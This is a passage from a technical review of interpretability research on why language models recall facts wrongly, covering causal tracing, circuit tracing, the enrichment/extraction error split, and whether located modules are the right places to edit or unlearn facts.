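Causal tracing starts from a run in which the model gives the right answer, but there is no such run when the model retrieves the wrong fact. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Italy", a probability of only 0.05 on the original prompt and 0.04 after noise is added. The fractional effect divides the probability recovered by patching by the probability lost to noise, which here is only 0.01. A patched probability of 0.045 therefore gives an effect of 0.5, and 0.06 gives an effect of 2, although the model answers wrongly in every case.

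Tracing the wrong answer avoids the small denominator, but it can find only the modules that supply "Rome". Removing them may leave "Spain" in first place instead of "Italy". To find the modules that should have supplied "Italy", researchers need a run in which some module did supply it.

The most natural substitute is another phrasing of the question that the model answers correctly. Researchers can copy vectors from the successful run into the failed run, one module at a time, and see which modules' vectors correct the answer. The two prompts may differ in length, so researchers need to match tokens by role. They pair the subject's last token in one prompt with the subject's last token in the other, and do the same with the last token of each prompt.

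Word order can help locate the error before any patching. If both prompts begin with "The Colosseum", the vectors at "Colosseum" are identical in both runs, because later words can't affect them. The difference between the successful and failed runs must then arise at later tokens. If one prompt is "Which country is the Colosseum in?", the words before the subject differ, so enrichment may differ too.

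When no phrasing works, researchers can instead add small amounts of noise to the subject's embeddings and keep a run in which the model answers "Italy" to use as the correct run. However, the noise may produce the right answer by accident. If it erases the subject's information, the relation heads still promote countries in general, and the model may answer "Italy" simply because it is a common one. Researchers can test for this by adding the same noise to landmarks in other countries. If the model starts answering "Italy" for those too, the run reveals little about how it recalls the Colosseum.

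A third substitute is a vector from another layer of the same failed run, which can help if the right information is present but appears in a layer too early or too late for the modules that use it.

*Circuit tracing*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, needs no correct run at all. It replaces the model's MLPs with components called cross-layer transcoders, which imitate them using sparse features, and keeps the model's own attention. It then draws a graph of how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

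$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s\, v_{\text{in},t}^\top\, J_\ell\, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

where $z_s$ is how active feature $s$ is, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is what it adds at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the model carries that addition to feature $t$, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the pattern to which $t$ responds. For the Colosseum error, the graph could show whether any feature for Italy was active and which features promoted "Rome".

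Circuit tracing holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can show what a head copied but not why the head attended to that token. In some extraction failures, researchers need to know why. The replacement components also only approximate the real MLPs, so a graph is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test by changing activations in the original model.

### Late MLPs in errors on known facts

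*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares phrasings that get a correct answer from a model with phrasings that don't. The researchers asked Llama-2-7B-chat for each fact in up to four ways and kept the facts it got right with some phrasings and wrong with others. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the mathematician Isaac Barrow's field of expertise, but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

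They then applied the logit lens to the last token at each layer. At the layer where the right answer ranked first most often, it did so in 78% of successful runs and 31% of failed ones, averaged over types of fact. Part of this gap is due to how the groups are defined, since a run that ends with the right answer will usually have it in first place shortly before the end. The 31% is more informative because it suggests that, although the right answer never ranked first in most failed runs, in a substantial minority it did and was overtaken at a later layer.

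Jiang and colleagues measured how much each module added directly to the score of each answer. In successful runs, attention and MLPs contributed about equally to the right answer, mostly around layer 20 of 32. In failed runs, some information about the right answer still arrived around layer 20, but the MLPs in the last layers then lowered the right answer's score and raised the wrong answer's score.

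These modules act in late layers and at the last token, so they are not the MLPs responsible for enrichment. The result fits the extraction failures Yu and colleagues describe.

The late MLPs may not be the original cause. A direct contribution shows which module wrote the wrong answer into the residual stream, but that module may only have been responding to a faulty input. When Jiang and colleagues set module outputs to zero, the subject's tokens had less influence on the answer in failed runs than in successful ones. They suggest that the model first misinterprets the question, then extracts too little information, and finally the late MLPs favour something else. If so, changing only the late MLPs would address only the last step of the failure.

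The mix of error types also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers sorted a sample of about 200 wrong answers by hand, and only about half named a wrong entity. The rest expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant, like the reply about Barrow. Late MLPs that promote "not clear" may be responding to the form of a question in a chat, which is a different problem from recalling the wrong country. A useful follow-up would separate these groups and patch late MLP outputs from successful runs into failed ones.

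A classifier trained on the lens curves distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 88% accuracy for this model and 82% to 88% for three others. The classifier can detect an error without identifying its cause, since a wrong answer may leave traces in many modules that didn't help produce it.

### Does a head do what its label says?

Researchers often assign an attention head a role, such as "selects the country", based on three findings: removing the head damages the answer, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its output repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether these findings justify the label. For example, if a head carries a request to add, moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

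Quirke studied Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen, removing five selected attention heads cut the probability of the right answer to time calculations by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head.

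But the head didn't carry the request to add. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. In a control, he moved the output from another prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the corresponding probability rose by a factor of about 3.8. So the head's output seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from. Across the three models, Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads whose outputs repaired the original prompt when restored at the prompt's tokens, but none transferred the operation cleanly.

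Some heads that failed the test may still carry a request, because the test used prompts that explicitly asked for something else. As a check, Quirke inserted a vector already known to represent a task. It had no effect with such prompts, but raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

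This study used factual prompts only as a control, so its result may not hold for the heads that extract facts. The same test would be easy to construct for those heads. A researcher could take a head's output from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and insert it into "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Italy", the head carries the request for a country. If it changes to "France", the head carries the answer. If it doesn't change, the head's output may depend on the rest of the prompt.

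This distinction affects which edit to choose. Repairing one known prompt only requires a head whose output fixes that prompt. Strengthening a head to improve answers to all questions about countries depends on the stronger claim that the head does the same job in all of them.

### What "located" can mean

Researchers call a fact "localized" in three senses, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. It can be localized for a probe, meaning that the probe can read the fact from a few modules. It can be localized causally, meaning that changing the activations of a few modules changes the answer. Or it can be localized for editing, meaning that changing a few weights corrects the answer without making other answers wrong.

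For the Colosseum error, a probe might decode "Italy" from an MLP's output at the subject, while the patch that repairs the answer involves a later attention head. The best weights to train could be in neither module. Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and where an edit worked best.

Claims about location also depend on the unit of analysis. Information spread over thousands of neurons may occupy only a few sparse features, so the same vector can be described as spread out or concentrated. Phrasing matters too, since a module that repairs the answer to one version of a question may have no effect on another. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement on paraphrases, checking other behaviours for side effects, and comparing the selected modules with randomly chosen ones of the same size. The random comparison is especially useful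 for errors, because a wrong answer that leads by a small margin may change under almost any disturbance.

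## A worked case: weak enrichment and failed extraction

Yu and colleagues took one correction through every stage. They sorted models' errors, checked the suspected modules by patching, built a loss based on the findings and tested the retrained models. A first version, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), came out in March 2024 with a diagnosis but no correction, and they added one that June. The work is early for this field, and the models are older still. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Pythia-6.9B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B date from 2023.

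### Sorting the errors

The queries came from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in statements such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". Yu and colleagues kept relations in which each subject has only one correct object, such as capital cities, native languages and headquarters. This gave them about 80,000 queries. They considered only capitalized words as answers and dropped any query for which none of the model's 50 most likely tokens was capitalized. That left 50,682 queries for Llama-2 but only 32,477 for GPT-J, so the two models' results come from different sets of queries.

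For each error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token, $m_s^{\ell}$, in every layer $\ell$. They then took the best rank that the true object $o$ reached anywhere:

$$\rho(o) = \min_{\ell}\ \text{rank of } o \text{ in } \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(m_s^{\ell})\big)$$

Here LN is the rescaling that the model normally applies to a vector before the output matrix. An error counts as an extraction error if $\rho(o)$ is within the top 1% of the vocabulary, and as an enrichment error otherwise. The top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models.

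| Model | Accuracy | Number of errors | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The vast majority of correctly answered queries also pass the 1% threshold, which gives the rule some support. But the rule makes it easy to classify an error as an extraction failure. If the true object's rank were random and independent in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in $1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 28\%$ of cases. Correlation between ranks in neighbouring layers lowers this figure, but common answers such as "English" may raise it by ranking high for almost any subject. Yu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run the rule on a randomly chosen wrong object of the same type.

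The GPT-J row is also odd. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than the newer models, but it answered slightly more of its queries correctly than Pythia did. The logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLPs, in which case some of the errors classed as enrichment errors are extraction errors.

Some of the errors come from wrong labels or ambiguous prompts rather than failed recall. In one published example of failed extraction, Llama-2 completes "Vladimir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia". The dataset marks this wrong because it lists Germany, but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. In one of the enrichment errors, the model completes a statement that a Ukrainian magazine "is formed in" with "April". The expected answer is "Ukraine", but "April" is a reasonable answer to when the magazine was formed. The rule that answers must be capitalized words may have produced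 this answer by excluding years.

The study also never separates missing facts from retrieval errors, which is a bigger gap. Kim and colleagues' rewording test could help. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if some change of prompt or decoding fixes it, and a *confabulation* if none does. If the 1% rule works, extraction errors should mostly be semantic illusions. ParaRel already has the data to check this, since it contains several wordings of each fact.

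### How the two kinds of error differ

Yu and colleagues looked for differences that don't depend on the lens. They measured how strongly each subject is associated with an answer by taking the inner product of their input embeddings. For extraction errors, the average was 1.17 for the right answer and 1.69 for the wrong one. For enrichment errors, the averages were lower, at 0.47 and 0.81. The wrong answer had the stronger association in both classes, and extraction errors stand out mainly because the subject is strongly associated with both answers.

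Yu and colleagues separated the classes more clearly by adding noise to the subject's embeddings. The model came to prefer the right answer in about 55% of trials on extraction errors and only 14% on enrichment errors. They take this to mean that a model making an extraction error is one step away from the right answer. This is plausible, although noise can also produce the right answer by accident.

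A third measure, entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, doesn't support the paper's claim that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors. Average entropy was slightly higher for extraction errors (4.76, against 4.54 for enrichment errors). In the first version of the study, which sorted Llama-2's errors differently, entropy was higher for enrichment errors.

That first version also tracked the two steps across 32 training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The lower MLPs learned to supply right answers during roughly the first half of training, and the upper attention layers began to select them only afterwards. On questions that the final model got wrong at the extraction step, the MLPs had developed much as they did for correctly answered questions, but the attention layers never learned to select the answer. At least for this model, extraction seems to fail because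 the model has not fully learned it, so further training is a sensible remedy.

### The patching check

Yu and colleagues then checked the two classes with a version of causal tracing. They scored each run by the log ratio of the wrong answer $o'$ to the right answer $o$:

$$y = \log \frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

The first run is the ordinary failed one. In the second, they add noise to the subject's embeddings, keep noise that lowers the ratio, and call the lowered ratio $y'$. In the third, they exchange one vector between the runs and call the resulting ratio $y''$.

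They describe the direction of this exchange in two incompatible ways. In the listed steps, the vector from the failed run goes into the noised run, which tests whether that vector can bring the error back. In their explanation of the result, the vector from the noised run goes into the failed run, which would test whether replacing the vector can repair the answer. Their formula for the effect, $y'' - y$, compares the third run with the original failure. If the steps are right, the original failure is the wrong baseline, because most of the change comes from the noise.

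In the study's averages, the noise lowered the ratio from 11.7 to 2.3. A patch into the noised run that had no effect would leave the ratio at 2.3 and still score $2.3 - 11.7 = -9.4$, which would look like a large repair. The first version of the study instead compares the third run with the second, $y'' - y'$, so a patch with no effect scores zero. The experiment was therefore probably the first kind, which inserted vectors from the failed run and measured how much of the error returned.

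Those averages also weaken the case for calling the noised run truthful. A log ratio of 2.3 means that the model still assigned the wrong answer about ten times the probability of the right one, down from about 120,000 times before the noise. According to the main text, only noise with $y' < 1$ qualified, but runs that all fall below 1 can't average 2.3.

Even with these problems, the result supports the view that enrichment and extraction fail separately. The largest patching effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention at the last token for extraction errors. This evidence is stronger than the first version's, which used the patching effects to define the classes (31.9% early and 68.1% late for Llama-2). The revised study defines the classes with the lens and then tests them with patching.

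However, the revised check covers only those two sites. In the first version, Yu and colleagues patched more widely and found that upper-layer MLPs at the last relation token were also an important source of errors. Jiang and colleagues later found that the same type of module promotes wrong answers in Llama-2. By leaving these MLPs out, Yu and colleagues made the division between MLPs that enrich and attention that extracts look cleaner than it did in their earlier data.

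### What the loss rewards

The correction adds the layer-wise loss, read at layers 20 to 25, to the loss of ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\ell=20}^{25} \log p_m^{\ell}(y) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\ell=20}^{25} \log \frac{p_a^{\ell}(y)}{p_a^{\ell}(y')}$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are again the right and wrong answers, and $\lambda$ is 1. The first term is the usual loss at the end of the network, averaged over the tokens of the question and its right answer.

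The second term trains each of six MLPs to give the right answer a higher probability under the lens. If the lens gives "Italy" a probability of 1% in an MLP's output, that layer adds $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.7. Six layers at 1% add up to about 28, so early in training this term can easily outweigh the ordinary loss.

The third term concerns only the margin between two answers. Both probabilities come from the same attention output $a^{\ell}$, so the softmax denominator cancels and leaves a difference of logits:

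$$\log \frac{p_a^{\ell}(y)}{p_a^{\ell}(y')} = (u_y - u_{y'})^\top\,\text{LN}(a^{\ell})$$

where $u_y$ and $u_{y'}$ are the two answers' output vectors. If the model had answered "Rome", this term would push attention from "Rome" towards "Italy" and put no direct pressure on "Spain". The other two terms have to keep third candidates down.

Both added terms use only the first token of an answer. That works for "Italy", but one training question has the answer "Sir Ernest Rutherford", for which the layer-wise terms would mostly reward "Sir". On TruthfulQA, a right and a wrong answer about eating watermelon seeds can both begin with "You". If the wrong answer is also cut to its first token, the margin is zero and the attention term gives no training signal.

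Computing the loss at particular layers doesn't limit which weights change, and Yu and colleagues don't mention freezing any. So their method is full fine-tuning with a targeted loss, and its results can't show what happens when only the faulty modules change.

The loss also matches the diagnosis only loosely. Enrichment happens at the subject in lower and middle layers, while the loss uses MLPs in layers 20 to 25 and its formula doesn't specify the token. Yu and colleagues chose these layers because they saw the most information about the right answer there. If they read the MLPs at the last token, which seems likely because ordinary questions don't come with marked subjects, the second term trains something other than enrichment. It may instead be correcting the late MLPs that the revised patching check left out.

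### What the repair achieved

Yu and colleagues diagnosed errors on ParaRel but trained on errors from Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, without sorting those errors first. They define *effectiveness* as accuracy on GPT-4's paraphrases of the questions a model originally got wrong.

Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they compared the layer-wise loss with three other methods. One puts five example questions with answers in the prompt. DoLa changes how the model chooses each token, by contrasting the predictions of late and early layers. MEND trains a second network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a more precise weight change, here confined to the last three MLPs. Each cell gives effectiveness, then specificity, in percent:

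| Method | Llama-2, Natural Questions | Pythia, Natural Questions | GPT-J, Natural Questions | Llama-2, TruthfulQA | Pythia, TruthfulQA | GPT-J, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 27.5 / 91.7 | 22.6 / 98.5 | 13.8 / 74.9 | 36.8 / 97.9 | 28.3 / 92.0 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| DoLa | 27.0 / 69.6 | 23.8 / 66.5 | 16.8 / 71.7 | 43.4 / 81.0 | 46.6 / 88.4 | 37.9 / 90.0 |
| MEND | 39.8 / 86.9 | 34.3 / 91.8 | 36.7 / 89.2 | 33.7 / 40.5 | 25.4 / 50.4 | 33.3 / 83.7 |
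| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 / 82.3 | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.4 / 86.0 | 44.1 / 96.5 | 34.7 / 96.7 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| Layer-wise loss | 47.6 / 95.5 | 46.9 / 92.4 | 43.8 / 89.4 | 48.2 / 95.6 | 45.9 / 93.5 | 49.7 / 95.8 |

The layer-wise loss repaired more errors than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, by 4 to 11 points. DoLa was the only method to beat it on effectiveness in any comparison, by 0.7 points for Pythia on TruthfulQA, but DoLa also turned more correct answers into wrong ones.

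The case for it is much weaker on specificity. Its 13-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from one comparison, Llama-2 on Natural Questions. In three others the advantage was 2.5 to 3.5 points, and in the remaining two ordinary fine-tuning did better. Putting five examples in the prompt gave the best specificity of any method in three of the six comparisons, though it repaired far fewer errors. Yu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so the smallest differences are weak evidence.

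MEND is the only method in the table that confines its weight changes to a few modules. On Natural Questions, it preserved more correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning for all three models. But on TruthfulQA, Llama-2 kept only 40.5% of its correct answers after MEND, and Pythia kept about half. Confining an update therefore doesn't guarantee specificity, although the losses may be due more to MEND itself, or to the choice of the last three MLPs, than to confinement in general.

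It is also unclear why the layer-wise loss worked. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it uses the model's wrong answer, so part of the improvement could come from training against that answer. One control would apply the same margin to the final output, and another would apply the same loss at randomly chosen layers. Without these controls, the results show that the full method repairs the trained errors better than plain fine-tuning, but not that the diagnosis caused the improvement.

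### What paraphrases leave untested

The effectiveness questions ask for facts the model had just seen in eight passes of training, with the answers supplied. A model can do well on them by learning each answer separately and recognizing the reworded question. Learning answers this way is useful for correcting a list of known errors, but the questions are a modest test of a method meant to repair the recall process. If training had made extraction more reliable in general, the model should also improve on errors left out of training. Yu and colleagues could have tested this by holding back a fifth of the errors, but they report no such test. Out-of-domain questions differ even more from the ones they used.

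The paraphrases also make it unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. Rewording alone can fix a retrieval error, and the study doesn't report the unedited model's accuracy on the same paraphrases, so Llama-2 might have answered some of the 47.6% correctly without the training. The comparison with the 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning is still fair, because both methods benefit equally from easier wording.

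For the remaining 52.4%, Llama-2 may have learned the answers to the original questions without recognizing the paraphrases, or it may not have learned the answers at all. Accuracy on the training questions would distinguish these two cases, but it is also missing.

The training set probably also mixed retrieval errors with missing facts. Kaplan and colleagues' later results suggest that the missing facts could explain some of the damage to correct answers. Repeating the comparison only on errors that can be fixed by rewording the question would be informative, since a loss designed to repair retrieval should have its clearest advantage there.

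### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full sequence, from the 1% rule to the retrained model, on a newer model. Other work still uses the two labels. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists enrichment and extraction failures among the causes of false answers, but it takes them from earlier work and does not test them again.

The closest later experiment is by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025), who tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They blocked attention from the subject and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. If the distribution for a wrong answer moved more than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. Of Llama-3's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated,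 as were 14% of Mistral's.

These shares are very different from the 78% of extraction errors in Llama-2, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Yu and colleagues test whether the *right* answer was available at the subject, while Cheang and colleagues test whether the *wrong* answer depended on the subject. Their threshold is also strict, since it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it too.

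Associated errors do follow much the same route through the model as correct answers. When Cheang and colleagues disturbed vectors at the subject and at the last token, much the same layers mattered for both. For other errors, disturbing the subject's vectors had little effect, and those vectors were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most-viewed subjects and 1% about the least-viewed.

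Associated errors are hard to correct selectively because their internal vectors overlap with those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it had answered wrongly and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones. Correcting a fact could run into the same problem. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, weakening the link between Obama and Chicago may fix that answer but spoil a correct one about where he taught law.

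The 1% rule would need to change for some models. It uses only MLP outputs, and Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes more to recall in Qwen-based models. If attention supplies the right answer at the subject, the rule can miss it and misclassify an extraction error as an enrichment error. Choe and colleagues used 100 correctly answered facts per model, so we don't know how often this happens on actual errors.

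## Does the located module tell you where to edit?

A module can carry a fact without being the best place to change it, as Hase and colleagues found with causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had used their tracing results to choose which MLP ROME should rewrite. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, located modules differently and found that the choice of module could matter a great deal.

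### Editing each fact where it traces to

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, tracing effects were strongest in roughly the layers where edits worked well. Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. If tracing shows where to edit each fact, and one fact traces to layer 5 and another to layer 17, editing each in its own layer should work better than editing both in the same one.

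They used ROME to insert a false answer for each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. For example, one edit makes the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain". They repeated the edits at nine layers between 1 and 28, and scored each one by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Sweden}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Sweden})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Sweden})}$$

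If the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.97 (invented values), the score is $0.96/0.99 \approx 0.97$.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

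Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points, even though the combined regression let its effect vary by layer.

The result held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were strong in only a few layers. These should be the easiest facts to edit in the right place, but tracing added just 0.2 points.

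### When almost every edit succeeds

The 94.7% figure mostly reflects ROME's failure at the last layer, so it doesn't show that the choice among earlier layers matters much. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except layer 28, the last. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average there was close to zero. This isn't surprising, because a change to the subject's vector in the last MLP comes too late for any attention head to copy it to the end of the prompt.

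Scores this close to the maximum also limit what tracing can predict. Using only the layer, the regression predicted scores to within 2 points on average. The layer left 5.3% of the variance unexplained, so tracing could add at most 5.3 percentage points to the variance explained. Even if the tracing effect perfectly determined whether an edit scored 98% or 99%, it would add less than 0.03 percentage points.

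Hase and colleagues also ran a harder test, which left more variation for tracing to explain. They measured whether each edit carried over to paraphrases placed after unrelated text. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and tracing added 2.4 points, leaving most of the variance unexplained. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, tracing added about half a point. So the near-perfect rewrite scores explain why the original figures look so extreme, but tracing predicts little on the harder tests either.

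The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. As a rough check on damage to the model's information about the subject, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model generate short descriptions of the subject, then measured how much editing reduced the probability the model assigned to them. Editing later layers generally caused less damage, which is mostly the opposite of the trend for the other scores.

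### Five versions of the editing problem

Knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for strengthening or erasing it than for inserting a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other versions of the task. They edited the model with ROME, with fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers, and with MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style change over several layers. The last column gives the percentage points that tracing added to the explained variance in rewrite scores, for whichever editing method it helped most:

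| Version | Prompt | What the edit does | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Raises a false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Raises the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Lowers the right answer | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Raises the right answer | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noised subject | Raises the right answer | 3.2 |

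Hase and colleagues found that tracing helped most when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, where it explained about 9% of the variance that the layer did not. Fact amplification has the same goal but uses a normal prompt, so they attribute the difference in results to the noise. This makes sense, since causal tracing also measures what recovers the right answer from a noised prompt. Even for fact forcing, they found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle MLP.

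Hase and colleagues say that fact forcing has little practical significance, but of the versions, it most resembles correcting a retrieval error, because both edits have to bring out a stored fact despite the input. Random noise is a crude substitute for an awkward phrasing, and 3 points is a small gain. Still, given this result, localization may be more useful for failed runs than for successful ones.

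### Why so many layers work

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. This is plausible because ROME adds information to the subject's vector in the residual stream, and every later layer receives the sum. An attention head that extracts the answer at layer 20 can therefore use information added at layer 3 or at layer 9. But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

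Tracing may also fail to give a stable location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring edits, includes a few examples of tracing the same fact in different wordings. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and layer 12 for a third wording. The first two prompts begin with the same words, so their vectors at "Eiffel Tower" are identical. The different peaks must therefore come from how later tokens use those vectors or from the random noise, not from a change in where the fact is stored.

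Tracing has been more useful for broader choices. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. Tracing was less helpful for choosing the type of module, because both MLPs and attention layers can have large tracing effects. Editing experiments were needed to show that MLP weights were the better ones to change. Hase and colleagues describe both findings, but warn that the evidence for the token also rests on averages and would be stronger if tested fact by fact.

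Even on average, tracing effect and edit success don't match across layers in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The ranking of layers by tracing effect closely matched the ranking by edit success in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) but not in Dream (0.33). In Dream, edits kept working well past the layers where the tracing effect was strongest. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they have found the best place to edit.

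### Modules that look the fact up

Guo and colleagues accept the criticism of causal tracing but think the problem is what it measures. A module can affect the answer because it supplies the fact, or because it copies and formats a fact that another module supplied. They call methods based only on the final answer *output tracing*, a group that includes causal tracing and attribution patching. They expected these methods to favour modules involved in extraction. They instead look for the *fact lookup* modules, the MLPs responsible for enrichment.

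They did this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their first dataset pairs each of 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or football. Probes could predict an athlete's sport much more accurately after layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and after layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers.

Probes were impractical for CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of facts paired with false answers, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues used path patching instead. They first found the heads and MLPs that act directly on the answer's logits, then the MLPs that influence the answer through those components. Path patching still measures an effect on the output, but only along the path that recall is supposed to take.

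They then fine-tuned only the chosen modules to give new, false answers, while also training on other facts and ordinary text to limit the damage. The fact lookup, output tracing and random selections all had about the same number of trainable parameters. Of the two other baselines, one trained every MLP and the other trained the whole model. All of these edits trained many weights. In one CounterFact setup, the fact lookup modules contained 1.13 billion.

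Every method learned the new answers almost perfectly in the training format, but the methods differed more in other formats. In one task, Guo and colleagues edited the model to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then asked it to choose each athlete's sport from four options. Only the fact lookup edits transferred meaningfully to these questions, producing the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than any other method's edits.

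The advantage almost disappeared when Guo and colleagues reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. All the methods performed about equally, with fact lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice. This may be because a model can learn the edit as a single rule, such as replacing "basketball" with "golf", which could work in any format. Giving each athlete a random new sport requires a separate change for each name.

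On CounterFact, the fact lookup edits transferred best to multiple-choice questions and caused the fewest errors on similar facts. They also did best on paraphrases, except when Guo and colleagues edited 64 facts in four successive batches, where training randomly chosen modules worked better.

To test whether the original answers were still recoverable, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after causal tracing edits, compared with about 20% after fact lookup edits. If the original associations had completely disappeared, learning the sports of some athletes should not have brought back the sports of others.

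Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose sport they had not edited, then applied them to athletes whose sport they had edited. After output tracing edits, the probes could still identify the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After fact lookup edits, the probes identified the original sport less often and the new sport in earlier layers.

### Compared with training everything

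These results are strong evidence against output tracing, but weaker evidence that targeting works better than training the whole model. The difference is clearest in an experiment where Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer, along with its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

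| What they trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Modules from attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Modules from causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random modules | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Training the whole model already brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so training only the fact lookup modules could improve little on that. It did preserve slightly more general ability, with an MMLU score 1.8 points higher. Overall, it was only a little better than training the whole model, whereas training the wrong modules was much worse.

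Editing random modules barely made the model forget the sport even in the original format, so we can learn little from the multiple-choice result for those modules. Guo and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for attribution patching and random modules, so some of the differences may come from tuning.

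The retraining test follows a similar pattern, but the gap between 63% and 20% is only between causal tracing and fact lookup. Guo and colleagues report that training the whole model, all MLPs or random selections was competitive with fact lookup. The test was uninformative for their other tasks. When they had changed a whole sport, the original answers returned completely under every method, since relearning half the basketball players naturally generalizes to the rest. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% for any method.

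The probe results favour early edits because editing an MLP can't change the vectors at earlier layers. After an edit to an MLP at layer 20, a probe at layer 10 will still identify the original sport, however well the edit worked. In Gemma-7B, both output tracing methods mostly selected later MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, where causal tracing also selected some early MLPs, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs was competitive with fact lookup on the probes.

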